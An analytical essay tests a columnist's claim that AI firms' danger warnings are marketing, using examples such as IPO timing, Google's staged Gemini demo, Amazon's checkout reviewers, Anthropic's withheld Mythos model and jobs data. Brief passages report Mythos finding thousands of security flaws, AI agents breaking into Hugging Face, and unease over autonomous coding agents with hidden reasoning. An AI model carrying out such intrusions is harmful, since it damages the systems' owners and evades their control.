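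OpenAI has not yet gone public. It was valued at $852 billion in April, after a $122 billion funding round. By late June, Altman was reportedly considering delaying the listing in the hope of a higher price (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September the company set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). At the start of December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected to go public in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

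Executives' statements about the dangers did not become milder as the IPOs approached, though they should have if the prospect of an IPO made executives play down the dangers.

| 2026 | Progress towards the share sales | What the companies said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Anthropic raises money at $350 billion | Altman says some employers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway |
| April | Both companies prepare to list | Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for general release |
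| May and June | Both near $1 trillion; OpenAI considers a delay | Amodei and Altman soften on jobs |
| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion from private investors | Amodei warns that agents could take over the internet and calls for a slowdown |
| November | Anthropic lists at $1.5 trillion | Amodei proposes legal limits on the leading labs |

On 7 April, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that recent launches and announcements from both companies were laying the groundwork for going public. Two days later she accused them of selling through fear. In her account, then, the same preparations coincided with alarm in April and with reassurance in June. A company can say different things to customers and to shareholders, so this isn't a contradiction. But if alarm and reassurance both count as marketing, it is hard to think of anything Amodei could say that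 would count against the theory.

Anthropic as a company did not retreat from its warnings even in May. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) presents the two companies as moving apart, and reports that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah repeated Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI that month in a speech at a Vatican conference on AI ethics. Anthropic was also the company about to go public. The timing fits OpenAI better, though OpenAI was soon considering delaying its IPO.

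There are at least two other explanations for the softer tone, one of which is new evidence. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, nearly 90% of whom said AI had not affected employment at their workplaces in the three years since ChatGPT came out. Altman was already qualifying his warnings that month, saying there was both "AI washing" and some real displacement. He could have sincerely changed his mind, and Olson, who had been saying since the start of the year that there was little evidence of mass replacement, might have welcomed the change.

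The other explanation is that the warnings had become dangerous to the people giving them. Altman's San Francisco home was targeted twice in one week in early April, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and he wrote afterwards that fear of AI "is justified". Within days OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*. AI was also becoming less popular, and the economist Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, expected cynics to see the more optimistic talk about jobs as a response to that. An IPO would give a company another reason to care about its popularity, so Olson may be partly right, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell whether her explanation is better than the others.

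### A sincere belief that pays

In her February 2026 column on Anthropic's "cult of safety", Olson treats the fear as real. She reports that Amodei gathers the staff twice a month for a "Dario Vision Quest", a long talk about trustworthy AI, geopolitics and the effect of the company's technology on work. Boris Cherny, one of Anthropic's lead engineers, told her that anyone she pulled aside would say they were there to make AI safe.

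When Anthropic's rival Meta tried to hire its researchers in 2025, Olson writes, Meta assured them that it would move away from open-source AI, which anyone can use and alter and which Anthropic's staff considered dangerous. Meta was spending heavily on recruitment and would hardly have made this part of its pitch if it thought their concern was fake.

In this column, the commercial benefit comes from holding the belief rather than advertising it. Staff who agree about their purpose argue less, and Anthropic said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January alone. Olson quotes the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who says armies fight better when they think their cause is noble. Mallaby also offers a more practical explanation, that Anthropic concentrated on an excellent coding tool while OpenAI pursued several things at once. Readers can't tell from the column how much each factor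 contributed.

This is compatible with the modest form of the marketing argument, since a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. It is harder to reconcile with Olson's stronger language of 2023, when she called talk of AI's destructive power "a masterful marketing ploy", because a ploy has to be intended. In another column that February, Olson reported that according to staff, OpenAI's leaders had not expected ChatGPT to set off a market boom and Anthropic had been shocked by the impact of its latest products. If the companies were surprised by how the market reacted, they were probably not steering it very carefully.

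### Why build something you fear?

Olson asked in 2023 why companies would build AI if they truly believed there was even a tiny chance it would wipe out civilization. She added that building it conflicts with the "moral math" popular among Silicon Valley's AI builders, which holds that avoiding a small risk of an infinite loss should take priority over almost everything else.

The companies' usual answer is that someone will build it anyway. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave the field to those who care less about safety. This answers the point about arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic stays out and 8% if it takes part. By the same moral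 maths, it should take part, even though 8% is still terrifying. The argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence lowers the risk. It adds a more careful company but also another competitor, which gives the others a reason to hurry.

Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, finds the answer absurd. He imagines Ford reporting that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport has a point about the tone of such documents, but the comparison leaves out what makes the AI case difficult. Ford could keep its customers safe from the trucks by no longer making them, but if Anthropic stopped, its customers would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

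A company that believes its own answer should want rules that bind everyone, and Anthropic has asked for some. In a blog post that Tech Policy Press quotes, it called for slowing AI development worldwide to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

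David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Like Olson, he sees self-interest in the warnings, but Olson argued in 2023 that fear of a distant catastrophe helps the companies avoid rules, whereas Sacks thinks it helps them obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford. His complaint has some merit, because a company worth $1.5 trillion can pay for assessments and inspectors more easily than a start-up can. But a compulsory wait would hurt whichever company is ahead by giving the others time to catch up, and Anthropic makes some of the strongest models.

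The proposals are therefore moderately good evidence that Amodei means what he says. They would burden Anthropic, but they would burden its competitors too. Anthropic alone made the sacrifice of withholding Mythos from most customers, although this also brought the model a great deal of publicity. In September, Olson demanded that Anthropic halt its most advanced research. A halt would be much harder to explain as marketing, and Anthropic has not agreed to one.

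## How does Olson test specific claims about what AI can do?

Outsiders can often check whether a product does what its maker shows, though they can rarely tell whether an executive believes his own warnings. Olson's rule for such checks is "prioritizing evidence over testimony", which she states in *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026). She was answering a viral post by the investor Matt Shumer, who predicted that AI would soon decimate professional jobs and cited anecdotes such as leaving his laptop and coming back to finished code. She had applied the rule most successfully in December 2023, to a video from Google.

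### The Gemini video

Google announced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT had caught the company unprepared. A video released with it, "Hands-on with Gemini", seemed to show a person talking with an AI that was watching a tabletop through a camera. A voice identified a duck as the person sketched it, and said "What the quack!" when shown a blue toy duck. It kept track of a paper ball under shuffled cups, and when a hand silently made a series of gestures, it said the game was rock, paper, scissors. The video got a million views in about a day, according to the technology site TechCrunch.

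Google did include some small print, which Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes. In text at the start of the video, Google says it tested Gemini by "showing it a series of images", and in the YouTube description it says that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". In a passage that OSnews reprints, Olson explains that each response therefore took longer than it does in the video. But someone who read all the small print could still picture a live conversation with the pauses cut out, as Pixel Envy did.

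Olson asked Google about the video. A spokesperson replied that the company had made it "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The human voice in the video was reading out those text prompts to Gemini. Olson called this "quite different from what Google seemed to be suggesting". TechCrunch credits her with reporting this first.

Google itself had published many of the real prompts on the day of the launch in *How it's Made*, a post by Chen (2023), one of its creative directors. The prompts and responses show how much help Gemini needed. It described a photo of a fist as "a person knocking on a wooden door" and took two extended fingers for the number two. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when Chen showed it all three hand gestures together and added, "Hint: it's a game." For the cups, Chen first explained the positions and worked through two example swaps,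 and he acknowledged that Gemini still sometimes got the answer wrong. Google linked to the post from the video's description, but viewers had to click "more" to see the link.

Google's staff defended the video. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that "all the user prompts and outputs in the video are real" and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, called it "completely real" at a conference, Robison (2023) reports in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*.

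They have a good case on the outputs. TechCrunch accepts that Gemini seems to have generated them, though it found no documentation for the duck. Their case on the prompts is much weaker. In the video, the speaker asks only whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order, whereas Chen's typed prompt also included a hint to consider the distance from the Sun. Vinyals later showed that Gemini could answer correctly without that hint, but only after he told it that it was an expert on planets.

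Olson also compared Gemini with its main rival, OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra, the most capable version, beat GPT-4 on 30 of 32 benchmarks, or standard tests. In her column, which the Indian newspaper Mint ran as *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race* (Olson, 2023), she replies that most of the margins were only a few percentage points, that OpenAI had finished its model at least a year earlier, and that Ultra was "still under wraps". The year's delay is the best of these arguments. Small margins prove less, because two models that both score around 90% on a test can't be far apart on it. She was right that Google was behind, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting a growing consensus in Silicon Valley that Google had caught up and could win the race.

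Google was also closer to the product in the video than a reader of the column might have guessed. In May 2024 it showed Project Astra, an assistant that answers questions about what a phone's camera sees, in a demonstration that 9to5Google (2024) describes as real-time and filmed in a single take. Tom's Guide's *I just played Pictionary with Google's Project Astra* describes trying it in person. Google released spoken conversation to paying subscribers that August, announcing it in *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant* (Hsiao, 2024). The camera feature was due by the end of 2024 but began to reach users only in March 2025, according to *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing* (Sheth, 2025). A month later, Google started offering it free to everyone with the Gemini app on Android, according to the company's *The latest AI news we announced in April*.

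The public got voice conversation eight months after the video and live video after fifteen months. Olson could not have learned this from her question to Google. A company might stage a demonstration because the product is years away, or because it is months away and the launch date is fixed. To tell which, someone outside Google would have had to test Gemini on live footage and count its mistakes.

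### The people behind Amazon's checkout-free shops

In 2024 Olson wrote about the human work behind a seemingly automatic product, Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system, which the company was removing from its larger grocery shops. The system uses cameras and sensors to work out what customers have taken, so they can leave without stopping at a checkout. NextDraft's *Going Cold Turkers* quotes her column, "Amazon's AI Stores Seemed Too Magical. And They Were", which describes 1,000 contractors in India working on the technology. Olson concludes that AI "still often requires armies of human babysitters to work properly".

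The workers in India labelled images to train the system and also checked problem transactions, according to Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024). Labelling is a normal part of building AI and is weak evidence of how well the finished system works. The checking matters more, but how much depends on how often it happened. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* cites a report, which Amazon called inaccurate, that 70% of sales needed human review in 2022. In a 2024 statement to USA Today, quoted by Ohio State University, Amazon said its staff "validate a small portion of shopping visits" from recorded clips. Both could be true if reviews had become rarer by then, and Amazon could have settled the question by publishing the rate.

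The news site The Information, which first reported on the reviewers, complained in *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) that other outlets had distorted its year-old story. Del Rey (2024) reports in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* that Dilip Kumar, who co-invented the system, thought reports of its demise were "overblown". Amazon kept the system in its smaller convenience stores. Olson's basic point still holds, because Amazon acknowledged that people were labelling footage and validating some purchases. But her phrase "armies of human babysitters" suggests that the system could barely run without them, which the evidence doesn't establish.

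### Mythos and the precedent of GPT-2

Anthropic's Mythos was harder to check, because the company let only selected partners use it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, some decades old, across all major operating systems and web browsers. *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), an editorial from Olson's employer, Bloomberg, notes that Anthropic also briefed the government and worked with other companies to fix the flaws, and praises this as a "public-spirited process". Olson was more suspicious and likened the restricted release to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

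GPT-2 was a text generator, much weaker than ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first refused to release the full version because it feared malicious use. *Mythical monster* (2026) recalls that Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted the world needed time to prepare. OpenAI released the full model that November, and no disaster followed. Altman has since acknowledged the fears were "misplaced". Olson writes that the model's biggest impact was its hype.

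The precedent is a good reason to distrust Amodei's sense of danger, but it is weaker evidence about what Mythos can do. OpenAI was guessing in 2019 how strangers would use convincing text, while Anthropic was reporting flaws in particular programs in 2026, which their maintainers could confirm. *Mythical monster* draws the same comparison as Olson but allows that Amodei might be right this time.

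Withholding a model doesn't prove that it is powerful, because a company can withhold a weak model as easily as a strong one. An article published by the law firm Paul, Weiss nevertheless argues that the arrival of a model too powerful to release is enough by itself to end talk of "AI hype". Anthropic said it withheld Mythos for security reasons, but Fortune (2026) reported that some people wondered whether the company had enough computing capacity to offer the model widely, at a time when its annualised revenue had more than tripled in a few months. Both reasons could have applied.

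In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport objects that none of this was new. Security researchers had worried about language models since the first consumer versions, and he cites a 2024 study that used GPT-4 for attacks. This is a useful correction for anyone who thought the ability had appeared suddenly. But Anthropic's claim was about the number and seriousness of the flaws, and a study of a much older model can't refute that.

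In June Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, to the public with guardrails. The company admitted to Fortune (2026) that these would at first block some harmless requests too. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes the public release as Mythos with "some guardrails" tacked on, and accuses Anthropic of having "played the media like a fiddle". He also brings up GPT-2, and the sequence does look similar, in that a company announces a danger, gets enormous publicity and then sells the product. But a company that had found a real danger might do much the same, using the delay to build the guardrails and let its partners repair their software.

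Outsiders had evidence beyond Anthropic's own statements. By 15 April, *From Maven to Mythos* (mrgiorgi, 2026) linked to an outside evaluation of the model's hacking abilities, and other organisations published posts that supported the company's account. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That break-in doesn't prove Anthropic's particular claims, but it makes a comparison with the harmless GPT-2 look too reassuring. The most useful evidence would come from the partners, who could count how many of the reported flaws were real and how many their existing tools would have missed.

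Olson next looked at Anthropic's customers in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (27 May 2026), which opens with Amodei cutting short a European trip on which he was due to meet the heads of 50 large companies at a mansion in Oxfordshire. She blames Mythos for how hard he had become to pin down. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reports that developers at London workshops for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, told her they were worried about who would be accountable if such an autonomous agent caused harm. Some felt reduced to watching the tool write code for hours or days. Developers also complained that it no longer displayed text describing its reasoning, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026).

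Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Olson that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was poor communication. But a tool that is safe from intruders can still delete the wrong file, and the customer will want to know who pays for the damage. Complaints from some developers at a few workshops can't show how common the unease was. They are also odd evidence against the product, because developers could only complain of watching it work for days if it was able to do so.

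### Is AI replacing workers?

Olson has also tested the claim that AI is taking people's jobs. In her February column she cited the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no discernible disruption to the US labour market since ChatGPT came out. She also cited a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. Many had laid people off in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, but only 2% had cut jobs because of AI they had already put to use. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced 700 customer service staff with AI, then had to rehire people when quality fell.

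Her weakest evidence was a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. Shumer was writing about tools such as Claude Cowork, which came out after the trial, so readers could not learn much about them from its result. Preferring studies to anecdotes is usually wise, but AI tools can improve a lot in the time it takes to run and publish a study.

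In June Olson wrote that there had been "scant evidence" of AI models replacing workers on a large scale, and that recent studies pointed to working from home as part of the problem for entry-level jobs. Altman's admission in May that he had been "pretty wrong" suits her argument, but by her own rule it shouldn't count for much, because it is testimony from a man whose pronouncements she had told readers to distrust.

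In the same column, she argued that when technology companies blamed AI for layoffs, the more likely cause was earlier over-hiring. That may be right, but AI could also reduce hiring, and a survey that asks executives about layoffs would miss a company that had stopped filling entry-level jobs.

An unfilled job wouldn't prove that AI was doing the work, either. Employers may leave a job unfilled because they expect AI to do it soon, just as employers in the Harvard Business Review survey laid people off early.

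Olson's phrase "scant evidence" fairly describes the studies she cites, but a study of the whole labour market could miss an effect confined to entry-level hiring. Comparing payroll records from similar employers that had and had not adopted AI would help to separate the effect of AI from the other causes.

### What a columnist can check

Olson's checks need little technical knowledge. She asks the company, reads the small print, compares the product with a rival's and looks for people using it. These methods can establish how Google made a video, whether the public can use a model yet, or how many Uber rides agents booked in a week. They work best when the company answers directly, as Google's spokesperson did. Amazon disputed the reported review rate without giving its own figure, and a columnist can't force it to provide one.

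Low use also doesn't prove that a product works badly, because people may ignore a capable product that costs too much or that they haven't heard of. Testing whether agents are bad at booking rides requires asking them to make a few hundred bookings and counting the failures.

Claims like Anthropic's about Mythos need that kind of testing by specialists, and Anthropic decides who gets access to it. A columnist can still ask who chose the tests and whether the testers were free to publish results the company disliked.
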